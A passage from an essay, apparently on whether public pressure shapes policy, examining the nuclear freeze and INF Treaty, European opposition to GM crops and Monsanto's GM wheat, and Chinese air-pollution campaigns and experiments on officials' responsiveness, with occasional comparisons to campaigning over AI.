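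Congress did respond. A freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes in 1982, as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* reported that autumn. After the November elections, The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* cited CBS polling in which 55% of new House members and 49% of incumbents favoured a freeze. The House passed a resolution in May 1983, but a contemporary newspaper report, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, rightly treated it as a gesture, and the Republican Senate rejected a similar text.

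### Defeat in Europe and at the polls

The European protests began with a NATO decision of December 1979. The Soviet Union had been deploying SS-20 missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the American mainland. NATO offered to negotiate over these missiles and said that, if the talks failed, it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983.

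Millions of people demonstrated against the plan. Mass movements grew in nearly every West European country, and social democratic parties supported them. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US arms control agency, recalled that the allied governments were "scared to death" of their own publics. The Dutch government put off its decision until 1985. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor who had done most to bring about the NATO decision, lost power in 1982, partly because much of his party had turned against the missiles. But his successor, Helmut Kohl, supported deployment. The first missiles arrived on schedule, the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva, and the West German peace movement then collapsed.

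The American movement did little better. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but Reagan beat their candidate, Walter Mondale. No president ever negotiated a freeze. News coverage fell quickly after 1983, and in 1987 the shrunken campaign merged with SANE, the group that had campaigned against nuclear testing. NuclearBan.US's *Economic pressures and the INF Treaty* concludes that American nuclear policy did not change between 1981 and 1984.

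Congress repeatedly rejected Reagan's plans for the MX, a new long-range missile. It eventually paid for 50 of the 200 he wanted, though a freeze would have allowed none. George Shultz, his secretary of state, blamed the political climate for Congress's resistance.

The most famous piece of anti-nuclear television, *The Day After*, seems to have changed few minds. ABC showed the film, about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, to roughly 100 million people in November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues mention it as a film that moved people, and it certainly upset many viewers, but researchers who questioned people before and after the broadcast mostly found that opinions on nuclear policy hardly shifted. The film more clearly affected how much viewers thought about nuclear war and how they imagined surviving it. Most Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so there were few people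 left to convert, and those who wanted a stronger military could take the film as an argument for deterrence. Reagan, who watched it in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed and that the country needed both a deterrent and a way to make sure nuclear war never happened.

### What the protests changed in Washington

The Reagan administration took the freeze seriously enough to campaign against it. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many colleagues saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* describes how McFarlane told them to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days, spread across the country's main media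 markets. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

Reagan also changed how he talked about nuclear war. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He also told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Some conservatives were alarmed, and one activist complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

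Wittner argues that the administration's policy changed after its language did. Members of Congress wanted a commitment to disarmament before they would fund even a reduced number of MX missiles, and McFarlane said that this required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". The administration opened talks on long-range weapons in 1982. At the end of that year Shultz warned Reagan that the allies could not withstand the pressure against the new missiles unless the United States made reasonable proposals, and by March 1983 Reagan had agreed to soften his position in Geneva. That autumn he told Shultz that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader. In a 1998 book on protest and American arms control, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argues that public pressure helped persuade the administration to negotiate.

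This is fairly strong evidence for the second step, because the officials connected their concessions to public pressure. But most of them were speaking years later, and Reagan may have wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Beth Fischer once argued that he reversed his policy in 1983 and 1984, but in Gassert and colleagues' volume she describes him as a consistent opponent of nuclear weapons. In 1981 he drafted a letter to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev about a world without them, but his secretary of state talked him out of sending it.

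In Fischer's account, the protesters still had some influence. Most of Reagan's advisers opposed abolition, and the protests gave him political reasons to overrule them. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech against official advice, and during that year's campaign his strategists considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability". Reagan was unusually easy to push in this direction because he disliked nuclear weapons, so the case is weaker evidence about leaders who believe in the technology that people want them to restrain.

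The protests had a clearer effect on what Reagan offered. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its medium-range missiles and NATO would cancel its own. Reagan wrote that the idea "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". In recollections published by History News Network, Edwin Meese, one of his closest aides, called it useful for defusing anti-nuclear feeling. A senior arms control official thought its purpose was to make the talks fail, since Moscow would never trade 1,100 missiles for ones the Americans hadn't built yet. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted she went along with it hoping the Soviets would refuse.

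Then a Soviet leader accepted the zero option. By 1987 Shultz thought that going back on it would be "political dynamite", and the Thatcher and Kohl governments had to support a treaty they disliked. The largest protests were over, but leaders who had made the offer partly to calm the protesters could not easily withdraw it.

### Military strength or Gorbachev

President George H. W. Bush gave the opposite explanation in 1992, saying that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that peace through strength had worked. For the INF Treaty, this explanation is stronger than Wittner allows. A Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, and the Soviet Union had no defence against it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple" and later wrote that the treaty had removed it. If the protesters had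 stopped the deployment in 1983, the United States would have had no missiles in Europe to trade for the Soviet ones.

But the missiles alone did not produce an agreement. They were in place for more than a year under Gorbachev's two predecessors, who responded by leaving the talks and deploying more missiles of their own. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired. Fischer agrees that it made Gorbachev's work harder. Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space, the Strategic Defense Initiative, gave Soviet hardliners a reason to resist cuts, and for over a year Gorbachev refused to sign anything unless Reagan restricted the plan.

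Gorbachev therefore has to be a large part of any explanation, though he built on earlier Soviet military thinking. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, also in the volume, show that Soviet military planners had concluded in the 1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would wipe out the advantage of their larger conventional forces. In 1985 the General Staff drafted a plan to abolish nuclear weapons, doubting that the Americans would accept it but expecting to benefit from Soviet conventional superiority if they did. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the General Staff had intended. He wanted to end an arms race that was ruining the Soviet economy, and he eventually gave up modern missiles that his generals wanted to keep.

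The three explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The protests helped to get the zero option proposed and made it hard to withdraw, the Pershings gave Soviet leaders a reason to want it, and Gorbachev was willing to make the concessions it required. Of the three factors, his arrival seems the hardest to do without. Peterson, a historian of the freeze, criticises Wittner for giving the movement too much credit and passing over its failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when he and Gorbachev made the deal.

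### How outside pressure reached the Kremlin

Wittner calls Gorbachev a convert to the disarmament movement. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and anti-war organisations, but he was speaking to an American newspaper and had reason to flatter these groups. Notes from a private meeting in February 1987 are better evidence. They record him telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that he wanted to separate the medium-range missiles from the dispute over missile defence, and that "This will be our response to the state of public opinion around the world." That decision opened the way to the treaty within ten months.

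Gorbachev also had other reasons to stop linking the two issues. His advisers were telling him that the link had achieved nothing, and Soviet experts had concluded that Reagan's missile defence was unlikely to work soon. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* gives scientists much the same role here as in the earlier test ban. It traces how Soviet physicists in touch with American colleagues argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat a space-based defence, so Moscow didn't need to build its own. If Gorbachev believed them, he could drop his demand without giving up much.

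Contacts between scientists also mattered for nuclear testing. American groups such as the Federation of American Scientists sought out Soviet colleagues to revive talks on a complete test ban, and realised that Washington would want guaranteed access to test sites. Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985, and in 1986 he let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, which earlier Soviet leaders would have treated as spying. Evangelista argues that the scientists helped Gorbachev maintain the halt against his military's wishes. This is stronger evidence of outside influence than anything from the 1950s, because the Soviet government gave up tests it wanted. But the United States kept testing, despite years of large majorities for a mutual freeze, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

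Soviet citizens had no comparable influence. In 1982 a handful of people in Moscow, including the artist Sergei Batovrin, founded an independent peace group that became known as the Moscow Trust Group. It wanted ordinary Soviet and American citizens to get to know one another. The police harassed and detained its members, and the authorities confined Batovrin to a psychiatric hospital for a time. The Soviet government praised peace marches in Bonn but would not allow even this mild activism at home. The people who influenced Gorbachev were foreigners he chose to meet and scientists he already employed.

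There is weak evidence that public opinion influenced policy in East Germany. In 1983 its leader, Erich Honecker, cautiously distanced himself from Soviet plans to station more nuclear missiles in Eastern Europe. East Germans strongly opposed the arms race, and a reputation for peace was one of the few popular things he could offer them. But he also depended on West German loans, and that alone would probably have been enough reason for him to distance himself from the plans.

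### A treaty with inspections

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 and the United States 846. Each side let the other's inspectors watch, although Soviet leaders had resisted inspection since the 1950s. This is good evidence that rivals can keep to a standard even when cheating would benefit them, if each can check on the other.

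The standard was narrow, however. The missiles made up only 3% to 4% of the world's nuclear weapons. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it allowed both countries to keep the warheads. It left out Britain and France, at their insistence, and China, whose inclusion nobody then considered urgent.

China's growing arsenal later gave both the United States and Russia a reason to regret the treaty. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a missile the treaty banned, and in 2019 it withdrew. Gassert and his co-editors were surprised that so few Europeans worried about the withdrawal.

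## European resistance to genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. Farmers began growing them on a large scale in 1996, mostly in the United States. Many Europeans did not want to eat them, and their refusal eventually changed what American and Canadian farmers could plant. Unlike campaigners against nuclear weapons, who had to work through governments, opponents of GM food could also pressure companies by not buying it.

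### From mad cow disease to a halt in approvals

In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people through beef, after officials had insisted for years that beef was safe. That autumn, ships brought American GM soya, mixed with ordinary soya, to Europe, and Greenpeace and other groups protested. The public was now hearing similar assurances about GM crops, which had nothing to do with BSE but were also a product of industrial farming.

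Several countries had intense disputes over GM food at almost the same time. *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006) argues that these disputes turned national governments against the technology and led the EU to tighten its rules considerably. Shops acted faster than governments. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and its larger competitors followed in 1999.

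In June 1999 a group of EU governments said they would block new approvals of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules. The EU never formally declared a moratorium, but it approved none between October 1998 and May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. By then it had passed a law requiring labels on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. Companies also had to keep records tracing GM material from one buyer to the next. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed needed no label.

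This is fairly strong evidence that elected governments respond to public pressure, since the EU had been approving GM crops before the protests. But European governments had less to lose than the American government. The main companies behind the technology were American and Swiss, so European politicians could please worried voters largely at the expense of foreign companies. The researchers Lynch and Vogel, whose work Just Food summarised, cited estimates that biotech companies in the EU had revenue of $3.1 billion in 1996–97, compared with $18.6 billion for those in the United States.

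American and European opinion on GM food differed less than American and European policy. In a January 1999 poll cited in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, 81% of Americans wanted mandatory labels on GM food, but the government did not require them. Most Americans had little reason to act on their opinion, since by that August only 33% knew that supermarkets were already selling GM food.

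### What Europeans told pollsters

The EU's Eurobarometer surveys covered biotechnology six times between 1991 and 2005. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that optimism about biotechnology fell steeply until 1999, then returned to its 1991 level by 2005. GM food benefited little from this recovery. Among people with a view on all four key questions about GM food, 58% opposed it and 42% supported it. Supporters outnumbered opponents in only seven of the 25 member states, including Spain and Italy.

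Europeans supported other new technologies, including gene therapy and nanotechnology, and accepted some risk when they could see a benefit. They saw no such benefit in GM food, and even a lower price was not a convincing reason to buy it.

Most of them were not activists either. Gaskell and colleagues classed only 10% of Europeans as "active" on biotechnology, meaning they had talked about it, looked up information and probably attended a public meeting. Another 40% were "unengaged". This is encouraging for campaigners on low-salience issues, because shoppers who would never go to a meeting can still choose a different packet of biscuits.

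Opposition lasted well beyond the halt in approvals. Strong support for GM food had fallen to 5% by 2010, according to *Eurobarometer*, the campaign group GMWatch's summary of that year's survey. *Sustainable use of CRISPR/Cas in fish aquaculture* reports that 27% of respondents expressed concern about GM ingredients in 2019. This suggests less worry but doesn't show how far opposition fell, because a person can oppose GM food without being especially concerned about it.

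### How shoppers in Europe affected farmers abroad

The pressure began with a small number of shoppers. Suppose a supermarket sells a million packets of its own biscuits a year and makes 10p on each. Using GM soya saves it a tenth of a penny per packet, or £1,000 in total. If 2% of its customers stop buying the biscuits because of the soya, it loses 20,000 sales and £2,000 in profit, so it does better without GM soya even though the other 98% would keep buying them.

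Next, the supermarket tells its suppliers not to use GM ingredients. A biscuit factory that wants the contract must find soya that it can show is not GM, wherever the soya comes from. Competing supermarkets have a reason to copy the rule, since none wants to be the last shop selling an unpopular ingredient.

Importers then have to ask for separate supplies. Grain traders normally mix the harvests of many farms, so keeping GM and ordinary crops apart requires separate storage, clean trucks and ships, and tests along the way. All of this costs money, and a buyer who can't be sure a shipment is free of GM crops may buy from another country.

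The cost of European resistance can reach farmers even where the law treats GM and ordinary crops alike. At a 2001 hearing of the North Dakota Legislature, a farmer who grew both testified that his soybeans had always sold at a discount and that his GM maize had been "a real problem in the export market". Frito-Lay, McDonald's and the baby-food maker Gerber announced that they would not buy GM crops, although no American law discouraged them from doing so.

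### Monsanto's wheat

Monsanto, the American company that sold most of the world's GM seed, began field trials of a GM wheat in 1997. The wheat could survive Roundup, the company's weedkiller, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Monsanto claimed the wheat raised yields by 5% to 15%, according to a Guardian report in the Mail & Guardian.

Many North American farmers who already grew GM soya or maize did not want Monsanto's GM wheat, because they depended on foreign customers. Mother Jones' *Wheat Retreat* (2004) reported that Europe and Japan bought about half of the 5.5 million tons of wheat that the United States exported in 1999–2000. The country usually exports several times that amount, so the figure probably covers only hard red spring wheat, the type Monsanto had modified. Losing both markets would have seriously hurt growers of that type.

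Growing ordinary wheat might not have protected farmers either. A US Department of Agriculture survey of importers found that Japan and South Korea might refuse even non-GM wheat from a country that had approved a single GM variety. Reuters obtained the survey, and GMWatch's *USDA world survey shows widespread opposition to GM wheat* reposted it.

If GM wheat raised yields by 10%, a price fall of about 9% would cancel the gain (1 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.91), ignoring the cost of seed and weedkiller. If lost exports lowered the price by 12% for everyone, a farmer who planted GM wheat would earn about 97% of what she had earned before (1.10 × 0.88), and a neighbour who didn't would earn 88%. Each farmer would therefore do better by planting it, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. AI companies face much the same problem, which the farmers solved by pressing for a limit on all of them.

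Opponents of GM wheat first sought a moratorium in North Dakota's legislature, where the House of Representatives passed it but the senate rejected it. Then, on 10 May 2004, Monsanto announced that it was "deferring all further efforts to introduce Roundup Ready wheat" (Down To Earth's *Rounded up*). In June it formally withdrew its regulatory submissions, according to U.S. Wheat Associates' *Monsanto Withdraws Roundup Ready Wheat Regulatory Submissions* (2004). A North Dakota farmer who had campaigned against the wheat said it would have been a "commercial disaster" (Center for Food Safety's *Monsanto Pulls Plug on Embattled Biotech Wheat*).

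This is good evidence that rivals can act against their own interests to comply with a foreign public's wishes. No government had forced Monsanto to stop, and the company acknowledged that the market was too small. But the concession was cheap, since Monsanto spent about $5 million a year on wheat, roughly 1% of its research budget, and continued to sell its other GM seeds. American farmers planted 10% more land with GM crops in 2004 than the year before, according to the Hudson Institute, and in 2005 the United States had 55% of the world's GM acreage (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

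European shoppers had less power over GM soya and maize than over GM wheat, partly because much of the soya and maize fed animals, whose meat needed no label, and partly because farmers were already growing GM varieties when the boycott began. Wheat goes mainly into bread, and nobody was selling GM wheat yet. Campaigners would probably find it easier to keep a dangerous AI product off the market than to remove one that businesses already relied on.

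The comparison with AI has other limits. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what GM protests can teach AI campaigners, doubts that campaigns against individual companies would stop AI development, because AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotech companies do. One reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism*, another essay on past protest movements, objected that none of the GM campaigns had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. People also benefit from using AI, whereas GM soya gave shoppers no visible benefit. And a company can use a powerful model internally without selling it. Large customers such as banks and hospitals could still refuse to buy from companies that skipped safety tests, much as supermarkets refused GM soya. The EU's AI Act also sets legal conditions on access to the EU market.

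### The trade case and its small effect

The United States and Canada began a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and Argentina joined them a day later. They argued that the EU's moratorium on approvals broke trade rules, as did individual EU countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved. The EU denied that there had been a moratorium.

In September 2006, the WTO panel found that the EU had applied a moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. It found undue delays in the handling of 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also ruled against the bans in six countries, including France, Germany and Italy, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

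The complainants won the case, but the ruling did not require Europeans to buy or grow anything. The EU had already restarted approvals in 2004. According to a briefing hosted by the Oakland Institute, the complainants had not challenged the EU's underlying biosafety law, so the EU could keep strict rules as long as it applied them without undue delay. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate with trade sanctions, then agreed a month later to suspend the request. USTR still lists the case as "Pending".

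In 2015 the EU gave its members more freedom to ban GM crops from their fields, and over half used it. Europe still imported large amounts of GM animal feed and grew very little GM food. A trade court can strike down a government's ban, but it can't order a supermarket to stock a product its customers dislike. A standard based on buyers' choices is therefore harder for a rival to overturn than one based only on law.

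### China's GM rice

China's government wanted GM crops. President Xi Jinping called on Chinese scientists to "boldly research and innovate" in the field, and in 2009 the agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two insect-resistant strains of GM rice developed in China. Farmers needed further approval to grow the rice commercially, and they never received it. *GM trust shaped by trust determinants with the impact of risk/benefit framework* describes GM rice as still unapproved in 2019, although some farmers in five provinces were growing it.

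Chinese public opinion of GM food worsened during these years. *Attitudes in China about Crops and Foods Developed by Biotechnology* reports that the share of survey respondents who chose the option of following the government's recommendation on GM food fell from 28% in 2007–08 to 15% in 2010. Later, Cui Yongyuan, a well-known television host, circulated a documentary about the dangers of GM food and argued publicly with a science writer who defended GM food (*From Mind to Mouth*).

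*Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 2,063 people from every Chinese province. Of these, 41% opposed GM food, 12% supported it and 47% were neutral. Only 12% regarded a government ministry's statement that GM food was safe as authoritative, and 14% agreed that the technology might be American bioterrorism against China. The respondents were all attending an investment and finance course that Cui taught, so they were probably richer and better educated than most Chinese people. The percentages may therefore differ considerably from those for China as a whole, but the low support is consistent with a general decline in support across 17 surveys since 2002.

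European opinion may have influenced Chinese opinion. In the same survey, 41% of respondents thought that caution in Europe and Japan was a reasonable argument against GM food. According to UNCTAD, the United States also told the WTO that Europe's moratorium had contributed to restrictions on GM trade and research in some developing countries. The United States had an interest in making the damage look large, but the Chinese answers make its claim more plausible.

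GM rice is some of the better evidence that an authoritarian government will hold back something it wants because the public dislikes it. Even so, China already grew nearly all its own rice, so the government lost little by waiting. It imported most of its soybeans, however. From 2019 the government issued safety certificates for GM maize and soybeans developed in China, and in late 2023 it licensed the first companies to sell the seed. Both crops go mainly into animal feed and cooking oil, so people were less likely to notice them than GM rice, which they would eat directly. The government seems to have deferred to the public where it had little to lose and pressed ahead where it worried about depending on foreign suppliers. If so, public hostility would do little to slow Chinese AI, which the government considers strategically important.

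### Whether the public set the wrong standard

The main criticism of the European campaign is that it succeeded for a bad reason. In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found no good evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, as Cui and Shoemaker note. If that is right, Europeans made farmers give up higher yields and food companies pay for separate supplies to avoid a health risk that nobody has found. Most Europeans polled in 2005 even said that experts should decide such matters on the scientific evidence.

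The United States has made similar mistakes. In 1989 an environmental group campaigned against Alar, a chemical that apple growers sprayed on their fruit, and American regulators banned it. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* describes its cancer risk as minimal and says no other country banned it. Governments that listen closely to public fears will sometimes regulate the wrong things.

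Defenders of the European rules reply that safety was never the only issue. People may want a say in how companies change their food even when it is safe, and a label gives them a choice. Many also object to a few companies owning patents on seeds that farmers depend on. The National Academies' finding on safety doesn't answer these objections.

The reply justifies labels better than it justifies the halt in approvals, because labels let each shopper decide, while a halt takes that choice away from everyone, including people who would happily buy GM food. Supermarkets also reduced choice when they removed GM products, though customers could in principle have gone elsewhere. Limits on patents would have addressed corporate control more directly than delays in safety approvals.

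The GM case gives some support to Leicht's fear that public pressure produces crude rules. But the criticism applies less directly to AI, because scientific bodies were less worried than the public about GM food, while many AI researchers share the public's worry about AI.

### New rules for gene editing

Europe's GM rules were also slow to change. Newer techniques can make small, precise edits to a plant's own genes, and some of these edits could have arisen through ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer mutation methods still fell under the GM law of 2001. The EU did not relax the rules until 2026, when the European Parliament approved the change on 17 June by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026)). The new regulation will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

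The EU's new genomic plant law divides the plants it covers into two groups, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants once officials have verified them. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the GM rules, which require risk assessments and labels, and member states may ban farmers from growing them. Parliament insisted on excluding plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller from the first group, so Monsanto's wheat would still face the full GM rules.

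The organic farmers' federation IFOAM warned that patents on the new plants would concentrate control over the food system, much the same complaint campaigners had made about GM crops. It won a ban on the techniques in organic farming. Food from the lighter group will carry no label in shops, so shoppers won't be able to avoid it as they avoided GM soya. The seed will be labelled, though, and Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice* reports that this is meant to let companies keep separate supply chains. A supermarket that expected its customers to object could still tell its suppliers not to use the new plants.

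## Air pollution and public pressure in China

China's government gave up little by holding back GM rice, but cleaning the air meant a larger sacrifice because the smog came from the factories, power stations and traffic behind the country's economic growth. Officials also had to admit that their own figures had made the air look cleaner than it was. Even so, within about two years of an online campaign in 2011, the government had set a limit on the most harmful particles, published readings for 74 cities and started a costly clean-up. The case suggests that public pressure can move an authoritarian government, and experiments on Chinese officials help to explain why it might have worked.

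### A monitor on the embassy roof

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a monitor to advise its staff on air quality. It measured PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which can get deep into the lungs. Chinese stations reported PM10, which includes particles up to 10 micrometres, and PM10 had fallen, partly because newly planted forests had reduced dust storms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Embassy air quality data undercut China’s own assessments* (2011), the city reported 286 "blue sky" days in 2010, up from 274 in 2008, although the number of cars had grown from 3.5 million to 5 million. The official record could therefore improve even if the air got no cleaner and no one faked a reading.

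The embassy posted its readings on Twitter every hour. In July 2009 a Foreign Ministry official complained that they were causing "confusion" and undesirable "social consequences". In November 2010 the pollution exceeded 500, the top of the American air quality index. NASA's *Crazy Bad Air* describes how it reached 557 while Chinese figures put pollution at a moderate level. An embassy programmer had jokingly labeled anything above 500 "crazy bad", and the phrase spread before staff could replace it.

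China blocks Twitter, and the embassy's account had only 9,200 followers in October 2011, but Chinese bloggers passed the readings on. Some activists had bought a $4,000 monitor of their own that May and posted its results online. Volunteers in Shanghai and Guangzhou soon bought monitors too, according to LaFraniere (2012), in *Activists Crack China's Wall of Denial About Air Pollution*. In November the property developer Pan Shiyi asked his seven million microblog followers whether China should have a stricter standard, as The New York Times (2012) reported. Tens of thousands of people used his online poll to call for more accurate measurements, according to The Ecologist's *Blue Skies or Little White Lies?*

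Officials were reluctant to release full smog data. Shi (2011) reported in *Access to full smog data still out of sight* that the environment minister had dampened hopes of a quick change. Many cities had measured PM2.5 for years without publishing the results. A Peking University expert warned that counting PM2.5 could cut the number of "blue-sky" days in many cities by up to 80%, which would make the public angrier.

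But the environment ministry had already begun consulting the public, on 16 November, on a standard that included PM2.5. The state-run China Daily (2011) said the consultation followed "widespread calls" for more information. The ministry planned to apply the standard in 2016, which a Greenpeace campaigner called too late in AFP's *Smog sparks debate over Beijing air standards* (2011). The ministry approved the draft in principle on 30 December (Gao, 2011, *Ministry approves PM2.5 pollution draft*), and the government released the final version in February 2012. The nationwide deadline was still 2016, but provincial capitals and the cities around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou had to start in 2012, according to the reference guide *China: Air Quality Standards*.

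The new limit was lenient, allowing a daily average of 75 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, compared with 35 in the United States, according to the Associated Press' *China tells US to stop reporting Beijing's bad air* (2012). Public data was more useful to campaigners. The ministry told 74 cities to publish daily PM2.5 reports by the end of 2012 (SHINE's *74 Chinese cities to publish daily PM2.5 reports* lists the regions), and the readings appeared in January 2013.

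They appeared shortly before some of the worst smog yet. On 12 January the embassy's index reached 755, and Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, carried nearly 40 million messages about pollution. State newspapers and television covered the smog unusually openly. *China Lets Media Report on Air Pollution Crisis* (Wong, 2013) attributed this partly to the conversation on microblogs. That September the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national action plan requiring PM2.5 to fall 25% in the region around Beijing, 20% around Shanghai and 15% in the Pearl River Delta by 2017. By official readings, Beijing's annual average fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017.

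The government kept control over who could measure the air. In June 2012 a vice-minister said that embassies publishing their own readings were breaking diplomatic conventions and Chinese law. The Greenpeace campaigner Zhou, in *The diplomacy of air pollution*, conceded that the vice-minister had a technical point, because the American index is designed for 24-hour averages and the US embassy's hourly figures exaggerated the peaks. Chinese environmental groups were still unsure that summer whether their own monitoring was legal, according to CECC, a US government commission on China.

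### Whether the leadership wanted cleaner air anyway

Several accounts attribute the new standard to public pressure. Caixin's *China Goes to War on PM2.5* (2012) reported that calls for a stricter standard grew louder in 2011 and that the government "was swayed". An article in The Conversation claims that the public's reaction forced the authorities to act.

The dates fit a more modest claim, because the government was already planning to act on PM2.5 weeks before Pan's poll. On 22 September 2011, a senior pollution official announced that the ministry intended to add PM2.5 to the national standard, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. Foreign experts had been recommending this privately. In May, RAP (2011), a non-profit that advises governments on energy policy, suggested including PM2.5 in the air quality index for the most important regions. Officials drafted a plan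 for the most polluted regions between April and August 2011, according to a presentation hosted by the Asian Development Bank (2020). Those regions covered 12% of China's land but produced about half of its emissions.

China's leaders had also cleaned up the air earlier for their own reasons. They spent an estimated $10 billion on it before the 2008 Olympics, moving steelworks out of Beijing and switching homes from coal to gas. The State Council (2012) reported that average sulphur dioxide levels in urban air had fallen by 26.3% under the previous five-year plan, though no online campaign of this size had demanded it.

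The public may still have had some influence. By September 2011 the embassy's readings had been embarrassing officials for more than a year, so the announcement may have been a response to earlier complaints. The change in timetable is better evidence of public influence. In late 2011 the ministry was planning for 2016 and its minister was asking for patience, yet Beijing released trial PM2.5 data from one station in January 2012, and 74 cities were publishing data a year later. Experts and officials probably put PM2.5 on the agenda, and public pressure probably got the data released years sooner.

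The action plan is harder to attribute to public pressure. The smog of January 2013 alarmed both the public and the leaders in Beijing, who breathe the same air. A government that already wanted to reduce its dependence on heavy industry and coal could also use public anger to overcome resistance from provinces and state companies. In that case, the complaints still had an effect by strengthening one side of an argument inside the government, but a smaller one than if they had forced the leadership to do something it opposed.

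### Why an unelected government responds

Chinese officials do not have to win elections, but a protest can end their careers. Environmental regulators told Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues this for their 2024 paper, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* Local politicians press regulators not to hurt growth or jobs, so regulators tend to go easy on important companies. Once people start to complain, unrest becomes the bigger danger to regulators, and they get stricter.

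Complaints also give the central government information that its own officials might hide. Zhou notes that for years Chinese cities calculated daily pollution from 11 hourly samples instead of 24, so a city that wanted to look clean could pick the less polluted hours. Residents who complain about a chemical smell have no such reason to understate pollution. The environment ministry's national hotline and website received 1.86 million appeals between 2017 and 2019, and every level of government can see them.

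The Communist Party also bases much of its claim to rule on results, such as rising incomes and cleaner cities, so it needs people to believe its figures. David Vance Wagner, who had advised the Chinese government on air quality, told the Los Angeles Times that people would be "justifiably angry" if officials reversed themselves after ten years of announcing improvements. That helps to explain why officials resisted a new measure. But once people could compare the official figure with the view from their window, the old measure was damaging the government's credibility too.

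### Experiments on Chinese officials

These motives are plausible, but it is hard to tell from a single campaign which of them matters. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested them by posting requests on the online forums of 2,103 county governments. The requests came from a fictional man who wanted help getting *dibao*, China's minimum income payment, after a local committee had refused it. He and his wife had both lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school.

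The researchers randomly assigned each county to receive either this request alone or the request with an added threat or claim of loyalty. They checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

| What the writer added | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% |
| Others have the same problem, and they may do something together | 42% | 32% |
| He will report the problem to higher officials | 40% | 26% |
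| He is a long-standing, loyal party member | 36% | 25% |

Both threats raised the reply rate by a statistically significant amount, but claims of party loyalty did not. Most people who commented on the design beforehand expected the threat of group action to have no effect because it was so mild, yet it was the only addition that clearly increased public replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply lets an official reassure a whole group, whereas an official who fears his superiors would prefer to settle the matter quietly.

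The hint of group action raised the share of requests that received detailed advice from about 18% to 25%, but 58% of the counties that read the hint never answered. A county that replied did not necessarily provide a payment. The requests were also for help under an existing programme, so the experiment could not test whether officials would change a policy.

Buntaine and colleagues tested whether complaints change what polluters do. China has automatic meters at 24,620 large plants, which produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Regulators and the public can see the hourly readings, so a regulator learns nothing new about the pollution from a complaint, only that someone objects to it. Still, about a third of the plants broke a limit at least once in 2019.

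The researchers randomly assigned a seventh of the plants to a control group, another seventh to public complaints and the rest to private ones. From May to December 2020, volunteers filed 2,941 complaints when plants in the two complaint groups exceeded their pollution limits. The private complaints went to the regulator or the company by direct message, website or telephone. The public ones were Weibo posts that tagged the local regulator.

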